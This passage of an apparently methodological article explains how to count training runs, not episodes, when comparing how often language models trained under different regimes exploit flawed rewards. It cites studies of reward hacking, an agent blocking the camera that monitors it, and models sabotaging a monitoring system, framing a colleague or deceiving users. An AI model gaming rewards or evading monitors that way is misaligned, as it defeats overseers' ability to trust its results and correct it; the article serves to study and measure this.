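This is also the correlation between two episodes of the same run. If one episode contains an exploit, the run must be an exploiting one, so another of its episodes has a 10% chance of containing an exploit instead of 3%. The correlation is this 7-point increase divided by the largest possible increase, the 97 points from 3% to 100%, which gives 0.072.

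Writing the variance in terms of ρ gives

variance = [μ(1 − μ)/(kn)] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The left bracket is the ordinary variance for kn independent episodes. The right bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. With 1,000 episodes per run, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.072, or about 73, so the effective number of independent episodes is about 5,000/73 = 68. Testing 68 separately trained models on one episode each would measure the regime's mean equally well. The effective number can never exceed k/ρ, which is 69 here, so even a million episodes per run would add only one more.

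The hypothetical regime's correlation of 0.072 would often do little harm in other fields. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as the typical range for students at the same hospital or teaching program. With 20 students per site and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so a study needs about twice as many students as it would without the correlation. The hypothetical regime's design effect is much larger because each run has 1,000 episodes, while each site has 20 students.

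Medical researchers make the same calculations for cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole villages, clinics or schools to a treatment instead of individual people. *Randomised and non-randomised studies to estimate the effect of community-level public health interventions* warns that design effects are hard to predict for outcomes that vary a lot between places or over time, as many infections do. Exploitation is similar in this respect, since an exploit can spread through one run and never appear in another. The same article excludes trials with fewer than four clusters per arm from its definition, because no result could then be statistically significant. (A later section covers how many runs a test needs.)

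Kirouane and Petrocheilos encountered this problem when measuring accuracy. When their training data failed to improve a model's accuracy in Greek, they blamed the data and built five more datasets. They then retrained one configuration with new seeds, and its score changed by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been interpreting. The usual error bar for their 1,000-question test was ±3.4 points, but it accounted only for the choice of questions. More questions would have narrowed the error bar without reducing the variation between training runs.

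The three runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but this estimate is very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 2 to 28 points.

### Pseudoreplication

*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) introduced the term pseudoreplication for treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent units. In its central example, an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves in a lake decompose faster at a depth of 1 meter than at 10 meters. She puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the 16 bags is legitimate, but it can show only that the two spots differ. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. To compare depths, she has to spread the bags over several spots at each depth.

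The bags correspond to episodes, the spots to trained models and the depths to training regimes. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 published field experiments and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, lists three common forms, and all of them can occur with training runs:

- Simple pseudoreplication would be to train one model per regime and treat its episodes as replicates of the regime.
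- Temporal pseudoreplication would be to test one run at several points during training and count each checkpoint as a separate run.
- Sacrificial pseudoreplication would be to train several models per regime but pool their episodes before testing, which throws away the information about how much the runs differ.

Pooling episodes from several runs can produce more false positives than comparing single runs. Suppose a team trains ten models with the same direct-training recipe, splits them into two groups of five, and tests each model on 1,000 episodes. The two groups contain the same number of exploiting runs only 27% of the time. Otherwise their pooled rates differ by at least 2 points, and a test that treats the episodes as independent will almost always call the difference significant, so the false-positive rate is about 74%. With one run on each side, it was 42%, because two single runs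 are more likely to match than two groups of five. Using five runs per side brings the two averages closer together, but the naive standard error shrinks even faster.

Computer scientists make the same mistake with simulations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run with one seed, which is one experimental unit observed a million times. The guide recommends reducing each run to one number, such as its average delay, and analyzing those numbers. For exploitation, that number would be the run's observed exploitation rate. The spread of these rates reflects both the differences between runs and the noise from limited episodes, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate the two separately. However, a handful of runs can give a very poor estimate of the spread. Five directly trained runs would all be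 clean 17% of the time, and the estimated standard error would then be zero.

For language models, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish between an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, and the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers had studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and most relied on a few released copies. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new copies with different seeds so that others could check whether a finding held for the procedure. On one test, the original BERT scored higher than all 25, and on another it scored lower than all of them. (Some of this may come from small differences in the training setup.)

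They also point out that the choice of test tasks is a separate source of error. The variance formula above assumes that every run gets its own random sample of tasks. If all the runs face the same 50 tasks, and those tasks happen to be unusually easy to exploit, every run's rate will be too high. Training more runs won't reduce this error, but adding more tasks will.

### One DeepSeek model on each side

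Thaman compares one model per training regime, DeepSeek-V3 (exploit rate 0.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero (13.9%). He reports rates without counts, but his description of the setup suggests 275 observations per model. Each model attempted 40 task instances, apparently with six separately scored steps each (240 observations), and 35 chains of tasks, each scored as a whole. With that total, two exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero would give almost exactly the confidence intervals he reports. The total is also consistent with the 1.3% upper limit he gives for the two models with no exploits.

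His rates for the four task families don't fit these counts. V3 has a rate above zero in all four families, but two exploits can occur in at most two of them. Its rate in one family is 0.4%, but with roughly 69 observations per family, a single exploit would give 1.4%. The overall rates of 0.6% and 13.9% are simple averages of the family rates, so they have the same problem. Either the family rates come from additional data or they contain an error. Until that is clear, the agreement between the four families should be treated as weak evidence.

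The difference between the two models remains statistically significant even under pessimistic assumptions. If all six steps of an instance always had the same outcome, each model would have only 75 independent observations, but ten exploits against none would still give a p-value of about 0.001. Anyone choosing between these two models for similar work can rely on the result.

Thaman goes somewhat further, calling the comparison "strong evidence" that training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with more exploitation. He also says it isolates the later stage of training as the point where the models diverged. He is probably right about the stage, since the models have the same architecture and early training. But each model went through the later stage only once, so the difference could come from the training recipe, from chance events in a single run, or from both.

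Chance could explain more of the gap between the two recipes if τ, the standard deviation between runs, is large. If both recipes had the same mean rate and a τ of about 4.5 points, two single runs would differ by 13 points or more about 5% of the time. (This assumes normally distributed rates, which is only a rough approximation near zero.) With a τ of 1 point, such a gap would be almost impossible, and with 10 points it would be common. One model per recipe is not enough to estimate τ. It is 4.6 points in the hypothetical direct-training regime and was probably above 20 in some of the conditions in *Steering RL Training*. That paper used small models trained with faulty monitors, though, and DeepSeek's recipes may be much more consistent.

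Even a few more runs of each recipe with similar results would make this much stronger evidence about the recipes.

### A test that counts problems instead of runs

*Steering RL Training* had three runs for most conditions, but its main significance test doesn't account for variation between runs. For each of the 113 test problems, the experimenters averaged 30 scores (ten answers from each of three models). They did the same for three models trained without the flaw, then applied a paired t-test to the 113 differences between the averages.

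This test treats each problem as one observation. A significant result means that these three models would probably also differ from those three on new problems of the same kind. It doesn't mean that three new runs would differ, because averaging the scores removes the variation between runs before the test.

In the condition with a penalty and a monitor that was wrong 10% of the time, one run out of three exploited, and the average rate was 15%. Suppose the three rates were 0%, 0% and 45%, and the models trained without the flaw never exploited. The standard error of the average across problems would then be between 0.5 and 1.6 points, depending on how unevenly the exploits were spread, so the average would be roughly 10 to 30 standard errors above zero. Across runs, the standard error would be 15 points, as large as the average itself. One of these models clearly exploits, but another run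 with the same penalty might easily produce a model that doesn't.

The choice of unit hardly matters for the basic finding that the flaw leads to exploitation, because there was far more exploitation at the end of the runs with the flaw than at the end of those without it.

The experimenters knew that runs vary. They print the number of exploiting runs above their charts, omit significance results for conditions with a single run, and warn that a single run would often have misled them. They also seem to have used runs as the unit of analysis for one question about coding ability. They compared penalties with screening across their 30 runs, adjusted for the monitor's accuracy, and found that models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (p = 0.03). The same approach would have suited the exploitation rates better than the test across problems, but with three runs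 per condition it would have had little power.

### When the question is about one model

Per-episode statistics are still valid for questions about a single model. Hurlbert stresses that pseudoreplication is a mismatch between an analysis and a hypothesis, not a defect of the data. A company about to release a model wants to know that model's exploitation rate. If the model exploits in 100 of 1,000 test episodes, the 95% Wilson interval is 8.3% to 12.0%. This is the right interval for the release decision, and calculating it doesn't require τ². Training ten more models would be expensive and wouldn't narrow the interval.

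Milletarì and Kundu's framework also evaluates one fixed agent, so it has no term for training runs. That is appropriate for deciding whether to use the agent.

A single run can sometimes also support conclusions about a regime. Twenty years after his original paper, Hurlbert pointed out that certain experiments without replicated treatments still allow valid tests for a treatment effect. With training runs, the most natural case is when earlier runs already show how much variation to expect. If a standard recipe has always produced accuracies between 70% and 72%, a single run of a new recipe at 85% is good evidence that the new recipe is better.

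This argument works less well for exploitation, because a regime's runs can look identical until one of them discovers an exploit. Suppose three runs of an old recipe stayed at 0% and the only run of a new one reached 50%. The new recipe may not be the cause. If one run in ten finds the exploit under either recipe, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all stay at 0%, and their results can't be used to predict how high a fourth might go. If the recipes don't differ, each of the four runs is equally likely to be the one that stands out, so there is a one in four chance that it is the new recipe's run.

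### Students of one teacher

Distillation adds another level, because the teacher also comes from a training run and may pass its tendencies on to all of its students.

Suppose the team trains t teachers and distills s students from each. Let A be the variance between teachers (in the average rate of their students) and B the variance between students of the same teacher, so that A + B = τ². The variance of the estimated mean is then

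A/t + B/(ts) + E[p(1 − p)]/(tsn).

Training more students per teacher reduces the last two terms but not A/t. In the hypothetical comparison, τ² is 0.0009 for distilled students. The table shows the standard error for ten students, assuming the team tests each one on enough episodes to make the last term negligible.

| Where the ten students come from | Teacher explains none of τ² | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
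| One teacher | 0.9 points | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Five teachers, two students each | 0.9 points | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Ten teachers, one student each | 0.9 points | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

If the teacher fully determines whether its students exploit, ten students of one teacher provide no more evidence about distillation than one student does. In 90% of such experiments, none of the ten would exploit, which would look like strong evidence that distillation is safe.

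Medical trials have the same structure when a therapist treats many patients. *Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering in one arm* notes that the results may depend on the therapist's skill, training or enthusiasm, so patients who share a therapist tend to have similar outcomes. The clustering may affect only one side of a trial, for example when one group sees therapists and the other takes a pill. A comparison of direct training with several students per teacher would also have clustering on only one side, among the students who share a teacher.

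Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, measured how much student models inherit from their teachers. They made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept a risk of harm to people and one less willing. Both teachers answered the same science and knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen trained smaller student models on only the correct answers. They then tested the students in the role of a manager who had to choose between a business goal and someone's safety. Among students built on Qwen2.5-7B, those trained by the harm-avoiding teacher avoided the harmful option in 58.7% of scenarios, compared with 31.0% for those trained by the harm-accepting teacher. The teachers' own rates were 56.3% and 24.9%.

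The answers had nothing to do with safety, so a team can't assume that it has removed a teacher's habits by discarding the answers that display them. Students seem to pick up the habit partly from small choices of wording. The two teachers would have chosen different tokens at about 2% of positions. When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap between the students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and with students built on another model, Granite-4.1-8B, it fell from 23.5 to 9.5.

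The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these numbers. All three kinds of student showed the pattern with the Qwen teachers, but they shared those teachers, so the three results are not independent. With a second set of teachers, built on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and Granite students showed hardly any difference. Tang and Yen also made their teachers differ on purpose. Two teachers from the same reinforcement learning recipe might differ much less, unless only one had discovered an exploit.

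There is less evidence on agents, but it supports the same conclusion. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a coding agent with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and finds that the student uses all of the teacher's types of action. This comparison covers only one student and one teacher, and agents that work with the same tools would share many actions anyway. Every student in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic-puzzle experiment learned from o4-mini, so the results describe distillation from o4-mini, and another teacher might have cheated more, less or differently.

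Whether teachers count as a level depends on what the regime includes. If the regime is "distill from this particular teacher", its students are replicates of that regime, and ten of them make a sample of ten. The same is true of the starting model. All the runs in *Steering RL Training* began from the same copy of Qwen3-4B, which is fine for conclusions about training that copy. But the hypothetical team wants to know about distillation from reinforcement-learned teachers in general, so it trains a new teacher for each student.

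Training new teachers is expensive, but if the team uses the same recipe as for its directly trained models, each teacher can count as a run in the direct-training arm and also teach one student. The two arms are then no longer independent, so the team should analyze the difference within each teacher-student pair. If students exploit only when their teachers do, the estimate of the 2-point gap from five pairs has a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 points for five direct runs and five students of unrelated teachers.

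## Choosing the measure, the checkpoint and the runs to include

After training several models under each regime, the team has to summarize each group as a single number to compare the regimes. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can change which regime looks worse.

### Four summaries of the same runs

The table applies four summaries to the hypothetical comparison, assuming that the team knows every run's exploitation rate exactly.

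| Summary | Question it answers | Direct training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exploitation rate | How often will the next model exploit, on average? | 3% | 1% |
| Share of exploiting runs | How likely is the next run to produce a model that exploits? | 30% | 10% |
| Rate in the worst of five runs, on average | How bad can a model from this regime be? | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| Onset | At which training step does exploitation begin? | not specified | not specified |

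The mean suits a team that will train one model and release it without testing it for exploitation. But when runs split into two groups, no run is near the mean, and very different regimes can have the same mean. For example, a mean of 3% could come from every run exploiting in 3% of episodes, or from 3% of runs exploiting in every episode.

A team that tests every model and discards those that exploit would care more about the share of exploiting runs, because it determines how many models the team discards. If every run has an exploitation rate of either 0% or 10%, any threshold between those rates gives the same share. But if every run had a rate of 3%, the share would be 100% with a threshold of 2% and zero with a threshold of 5%. The share also doesn't reflect severity, since a run at 10% counts the same as a run at 90%.

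The worst run's exploitation rate matters when a single bad model could do serious harm, but it depends heavily on how many runs the team trains. If each directly trained run has a 30% chance of exploiting and each distilled run has a 10% chance, the probability that at least one run exploits is 1 − 0.7³ = 66% for three direct runs and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% for ten distilled runs. A team that compared the worst of three direct runs with the worst of ten distilled runs would therefore find the two regimes about equally bad on average.

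Noise also inflates the worst rate. If ten runs all have a true rate of 1% and the team tests each on 200 episodes, there is a 78% chance that the worst run will show a rate of at least 2%. Testing that run again on new episodes removes this bias, but the summary still discards everything about the other nine runs.

### When exploitation begins

Onset is useful for deciding how long to train, but it needs a definition. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language model judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer. Every ten steps, they collected 200 answers and calculated the share that were wrong answers of a particular kind accepted by the judge. Onset was the first of two consecutive checks at which this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value. Requiring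 two checks makes an onset caused by noise alone unlikely.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied coding exercises and set the threshold much higher, at the first step where at least half of the attempts exploit. The two definitions can give different results for the same run. If exploitation starts at 0.09% and grows by 6% per step, it passes 5% at about step 69 but can't reach 50% before step 108. If the run stops at step 100, it has an onset under the 5% definition but not under the 50% definition. The exploiting runs in the hypothetical comparison, which settle at 10%, would never reach the 50% threshold.

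Onset is also a poor measure for comparing direct training with distillation. An imitation step isn't equivalent to a reinforcement learning step, so "step 100" doesn't mean the same in both. Onset works better for comparing two reinforcement learning recipes.

Some runs end without any exploitation. Statisticians call these runs censored, because the experimenter knows only that exploitation didn't begin during the run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) also treats agents as censored if they finish a 20-step episode without taking the action under study.

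The standard tool for censored data is the Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates S, the probability that a run is still clean after a given step. At each onset, the experimenter multiplies S by 1 − d/m, where m is the number of clean runs still under observation and d is the number that begin to exploit at that step. Here is an invented example with six runs of up to 200 steps:

| Step | Event | m | S after this step |
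|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | One run begins to exploit | 6 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 90 | One run begins to exploit | 5 | 0.83 × 4/5 = 0.67 |
| 100 | One clean run crashes | 4 | 0.67 |
| 150 | One run begins to exploit | 3 | 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44 |
| 200 | Training ends with two runs clean | 2 | 0.44 |

The estimated probability that a run exploits within 200 steps is 1 − 0.44, or 56%. Counting the crashed run as clean would give 3/6, or 50%. Leaving it out would give 3/5, or 60%, and would ignore its 100 clean steps.

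Six runs don't pin this number down. The Greenwood formula, which *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) applies to agents waiting for a larger reward, gives S a standard error of

S × √(Σ d/[m(m − d)]) = 0.44 × √(1/30 + 1/20 + 1/6) = 0.22.

The 95% interval for the share of runs that exploit is therefore about 12% to 99%, and it relies on a normal approximation that is rough for six runs.

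The curve also assumes that the crashed run was as likely to exploit later as the clean runs that kept going, which is doubtful if exploitation tends to make training unstable. A simple check is to calculate both extremes: the share is 4/6, or 67%, if the crashed run would have exploited, and 3/6, or 50%, if it would have stayed clean.

To summarize the curve in one number, the experimenter can use the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the curve up to a fixed step. In the example it is

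60 × 1 + 30 × 0.83 + 60 × 0.67 + 50 × 0.44 = 147,

so a run stays clean for an average of 147 of its 200 steps. Averaging only the three observed onsets would give step 100. Now suppose that under another reinforcement learning recipe, one run begins to exploit at step 60 and five stay clean throughout. Its average observed onset is step 60, which looks worse than 100. Its restricted mean is 177 steps, which is better than 147.

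Deng and colleagues set the onset of a clean run to the last step of training instead of treating the run as censored. This doesn't distort the median if more than half of the runs reach the threshold, but otherwise the median is just the length of training. That may have happened with one of their eight test recipes, which had a lower learning rate. They predicted each recipe's median onset with a simulator and with five real runs, and both predictions had an error of exactly zero on this recipe. Without it, the average error rises from 11% to 13% for the simulator and from 24% to 27% for five real runs. Two groups of five runs from the same recipe therefore typically had median onsets that differed by about a quarter.

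With more runs, an experimenter can also study what makes exploitation start earlier. Lyu and colleagues defined the exposure of each kind of bad answer as the probability that the starting model produces it times the probability that the judge accepts it. They then used a Cox model to estimate how exposure affects the hazard, which is the chance that exploitation begins at a given step if it hasn't begun already. When exposure was 2.7 times as high, the hazard was about 10 times as high (95% interval 5 to 59). However, they had to fine-tune the model to produce the bad answers more often before they saw any exploitation. The 33 runs behind this estimate used only three starting models, so the interval may be too narrow.

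Using onset as the measure leaves out everything that happens afterward, including the level that exploitation reaches. In three of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a different exploit had replaced the first by step 300.

### Picking the checkpoint after seeing the results

Golechha and colleagues chose their checkpoints from just after the peak of exploitation, except in one run that they tested throughout. This choice suits their study of how learning to exploit changes a model's behavior elsewhere. In a comparison of regimes, however, it would measure how much a model exploits at its worst moment instead of how much the finished models exploit. The two can differ widely, as they did in the run that learned to exploit and later stopped.

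The peak is also biased upward, like the rate of the worst run. If a model's true rate stays at 3% throughout training and an experimenter tests 20 checkpoints on 100 episodes each, the highest observed rate will average 6.5%. A regime with longer training or more frequent checkpoints will tend to have a higher peak even if its models are no worse. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new episodes corrects this bias, but the result still describes the worst point in training.

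Always using the final checkpoint avoids both problems. Jose and Stastny (2026) did this in *Shallow Beliefs*, where they trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Runs that learned to exploit ended with exploitation rates near 100%. At that point almost every attempt gets the same score, so GRPO barely changes the model. The peak and final checkpoints would probably give similar results in those runs, but could give very different results in Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, where the reward sometimes collapsed.

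A rule for choosing the checkpoint can affect a comparison even if it is fixed in advance. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems that should delay exploitation. In real training, exploitation began 97% later on average with these orderings than with four others. Accuracy was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, but they measured it before exploitation began, and the models with later onset had usually trained for longer by then. The result is useful to a team that plans to stop training when exploitation appears, but it doesn't show that models learn more per step with the chosen orderings.

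### Leaving out the runs that stayed clean

Jose and Stastny compared ordinary models with models first trained on invented documents that presented exploitation as acceptable. Their chart of exploitation during training averages only the runs that learned to exploit, and this average ends near 100% in both groups. The final averages therefore don't show that the models trained on the documents learned to exploit faster and more reliably, with nearly every run exploiting after 10 to 15 steps.

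The hypothetical comparison shows the same problem. Suppose the team trains 20 models under each regime and gets exactly the expected results:

| | Direct training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting runs | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mean rate among exploiting runs | 10% | 10% |
| Mean rate among all runs | 3% | 1% |

The regimes look identical when only exploiting runs are compared, and the ranking can even reverse. If only one student in 20 exploited but did so in 20% of episodes, distillation would still have a mean exploitation rate of 1% across all runs, but its rate among exploiting runs would be twice that of direct training.

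Some experimenters might keep training new models until they have enough exploiting ones to study. To collect five from each regime, the team would need about 17 direct runs and 50 distilled ones on average. It should report how many clean runs it set aside in each regime, because those counts are most of the evidence about which regime is safer.

Restricting the analysis to exploiting runs is reasonable when the question is about what exploitation leads to. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether the documents would prevent other misbehavior in models that exploit. The documents did not prevent it, and misalignment scores among exploiting runs were 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and 0.25 to 0.36 without them. The restriction still has a drawback, because it compares nearly all the runs in one group with only the more exploit-prone runs in the other.

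### Models too weak to exploit

A low exploitation rate can also mean that the model can't do much. This capability floor affects a 2026 extension of MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method meant to prevent exploits that take several steps. MONA trains the agent to maximize an overseer's approval over a short horizon, while the overseer judges each action by its long-term consequences. One test is a game on a 4 × 4 grid where an agent can score twice by blocking the camera that monitors it. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited in 91.5% of episodes and played as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained using MONA with a perfect overseer exploited in 0.0% and played as intended in 99.9%.

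A real overseer would be imperfect, so Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the original overseer with a classifier trained on examples. The best resulting agent never exploited, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and did neither in the other 88%. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit, and that longer training might bring back either competence or exploitation.

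The zero is therefore very weak evidence that the learned overseer prevents exploitation. The relevant baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning after the same 1,536 steps, not the 91.5% it reached after about a million. If those agents don't exploit either, the zero can't be attributed to the overseer. Most of Heath's configurations also had only one seed, and picking the best of them after seeing the results is another form of selection.

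Some exploits take more skill than others. Blocking a camera takes a sequence of moves, while writing "{" takes almost none. But in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploitation began in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. A model that usually solves the problem honestly gains little from an exploit. Exploitation is probably most likely when a model can carry out the exploit but can't do the task, so a regime that changes the model's ability can raise or lower its exploitation rate.

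The team should report honest successes, exploits and failures separately. Suppose a directly trained model solves 60% of tasks honestly and exploits in 3%, while a student solves 9% honestly and exploits in 1%. The directly trained model exploits three times as often per episode, but exploits make up 4.8% (3/63) of its passing results, compared with 10% (1/10) of the student's. Khalifa and colleagues use passing results as the denominator when they report that 5 to 40% of solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, looked like exploits. The share of passing results helps someone decide whether to trust a pass, while the per-episode rate measures how often exploitation happens. The team could also explain the exploit to each model and ask the model to carry it out. If a model can't, its low exploit rate reveals little about its inclination to exploit.

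### What to fix before training starts

Making these choices in advance prevents the results from influencing them. Lyu and colleagues did this for ten runs, recording which exploit the model would learn first and a range of steps for its onset. They named the right exploit in nine runs, and all nine onsets fell within the range. For the hypothetical comparison, the team should write down four things:

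- **The measure.** The team could choose the mean exploitation rate over all runs it starts, with the share of exploiting runs as a secondary result. Testing all four summaries and reporting whichever is significant could raise the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%.
- **The threshold.** For example, an exploiting run could be one that exploits in more than 5% of 1,000 new episodes. If the team uses onset, it also needs to fix how often it checks and how many consecutive checks have to exceed the threshold.
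- **The checkpoint.** The simplest rule is to test the model at the last planned step. If the team intends to stop early, it should specify the signal for stopping and apply the same rule to every run.
- **Crashed runs.** After a hardware failure, the team can resume from the last saved checkpoint. If the training itself breaks down, the run should stay in the analysis, with its last saved checkpoint standing in for the final model. Replacing it with a new seed can hide exploitation. If half of the directly trained runs that learned to exploit crashed and the team replaced them until it had enough finished runs, the share of exploiting runs would fall from 30% to about 18%.

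## Testing a difference between regimes with few runs

Once the team has chosen a measure, each run contributes one number, and the team can compare the regimes using an ordinary two-group test with the runs as the sample. The number of runs needed depends on how large the difference between the regimes is relative to the variation among runs within each regime.

### How many runs a comparison needs

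By the earlier variance formula, a single run's observed exploitation rate has a variance of

V = τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/n.

The earlier sample-size formula for two models then carries over, with runs in place of episodes. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of runs per regime is

k = 7.85 × (V₁ + V₂)/(μ₁ − μ₂)².

In the hypothetical comparison, τ² is 0.0021 for direct training and 0.0009 for distillation, and the means differ by 0.02. If the team knew every run's rate exactly, it would need 7.85 × 0.0030/0.0004, or about 59 runs per regime. It needs about 60 with 1,000 episodes per run and about 66 with 100, so testing each run on more than 100 episodes saves at most about seven runs per regime.

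*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on Verma's own training runs, applies the same formula to accuracy. The standard deviation between seeds in those runs was about 5 percentage points, so detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

Verma's figure of 16 and the hypothetical team's 59 differ because their ratios of spread to gap differ. If both regimes have the same standard deviation σ and the gap is Δ, the formula becomes k = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². Verma's 5-point gain is exactly one standard deviation. The hypothetical runs have a typical standard deviation of 3.9 points, almost twice the 2-point gap, so the team needs almost four times as many runs.

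Verma warns that σ has to be the spread between independent runs. Using the spread between checkpoints of one run, or the sampling error of the test set, would give a meaningless answer. One caption in the book describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three runs, which contradicts both the formula and the caption's own table. Three runs per arm would detect such a gain only about 16% of the time. Verma also applied the formula to the book's earlier claims and retracted the claim that a compressed number format did not reduce accuracy, because it rested on a single seed.

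The formula needs a value for σ, and a small pilot study gives a poor one. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, worked through an example with a simulated running robot and two versions of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Five pilot runs of each version gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. From these numbers they calculated that five runs per version would miss a gap of this size 51% of the time, and ten runs 19% of the time. (The calculation fits a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs.)

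They then showed that underestimating the spread in the pilot leads to too few runs in the main experiment. If the true standard deviation is 1 but five pilot runs give an estimate of 0.6, a fairly ordinary error, the experimenter will plan for 7 runs when she needs 17. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

A pilot is even less reliable when exploitation is rare, because five distilled students from the hypothetical regime would all be clean 59% of the time. The experimenter can allow for this by calculating k for a range of plausible shares of exploiting runs, including shares low enough to make a clean pilot likely.

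### Exact tests

A permutation test needs no estimate of the spread. If the two regimes produce the same distribution of rates, the labels "direct" and "distilled" are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the runs into two groups of the original sizes is equally likely. The experimenter calculates the gap between the group averages for every division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a gap at least as large as the observed gap.

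With three runs per regime, a permutation test has only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three. Two of these divisions are the most extreme because they put the three highest rates in the same group, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

| Runs per regime | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

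Three runs per regime can therefore never produce a significant result at the 5% level with this test, however different the regimes are. Four can, but only if the two groups don't overlap. The usual Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so two comparisons would lower the threshold to 2.5%, which four runs per regime can't meet. With five runs per regime, the team could correct for up to six comparisons and still reach significance.

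When each run counts as either exploiting or clean, the permutation test is the same as Fisher's exact test, applied to runs instead of episodes. Suppose four of five directly trained models exploit and none of five students do. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten runs exploit. All four are directly trained in five of these and students in another five, so the two-sided p-value is 10/210, or 0.048. If only three directly trained models and no students exploited, it would be 0.17.

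With five runs per regime, the team therefore needs at least four more exploiting runs in one regime than in the other to declare a difference. If the true shares of exploiting runs are 30% and 10%, this happens about 2% of the time. The table gives the power of Fisher's test for this case and two larger differences.

| Shares of exploiting runs | 5 runs per regime | 10 runs per regime | 20 runs per regime |
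|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| 50% and 10% | 12% | 30% | 74% |
| 90% and 10% | 74% | 96% | over 99% |

For shares of 30% and 10%, 60 runs per regime give a little over 70% power, and the team would need about 72 per regime to reach 80%. The formula's estimate of 59 is too low for Fisher's test, which is conservative because only a limited number of p-values are possible.

The rare experiment that reaches significance will also exaggerate the difference. With five runs per regime, the measured gap in mean exploitation rates has to be at least 8 points to reach significance, which is four times the true gap. A reader who saw only that result would conclude that direct training is far worse than it is.

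### When four or five runs are enough

A few runs are enough when the regimes barely overlap. If the rates in each regime are normally distributed and the means differ by three times the standard deviation between runs, four runs per regime will separate completely 83% of the time. Whenever they do, the permutation test gives p = 0.029. If the means differ by four standard deviations, the runs separate completely 97% of the time.

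Jose and Stastny found a separation of this kind when they measured how misaligned their models became after learning to exploit. They scored each run by averaging ten measures. For eight of these, an automated auditor held long conversations with the model and rated behaviors such as deceiving the user. The other two were the percentage of 100 attempts in which the model sabotaged a monitoring system or framed a colleague.

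The four runs that started from a model trained on documents presenting exploitation as acceptable scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five runs without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and no other division gave as large a gap, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest this test could have produced. The reverse division, which puts the four lowest scores in the group of four, doesn't add to the count because the groups are unequal in size and it gives a different gap.

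The comparison with a third group gave the same p-value. Models in that group were trained with a prompt stating that exploitation was acceptable in this case. One possible objection is that training on the documents had already raised scores on the monitoring scenario before any reinforcement learning. When Jose and Stastny dropped that scenario, the two p-values rose to 0.016 and 0.024, which correspond to two and three of the 126 possible divisions.

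Their main chart uses a different kind of error bar, calculated by resampling individual test results pooled across all the runs in a group. They warn in an appendix that these intervals can understate the variation between runs, so they repeat the chart with one score per run, show every run as a dot, and base the permutation tests on the per-run scores. Anyone who compares training regimes could present results this way with almost no extra work.

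The p-value shows that reinforcement learning leads to worse scores when it starts from the document-trained model than from the original one. This is slightly narrower than the claim that training on such documents makes exploiting models more misaligned, because all four runs with the documents seem to have started from the same document-trained model and may share its quirks. To support the broader claim, the experimenters would have to repeat the document training as well.

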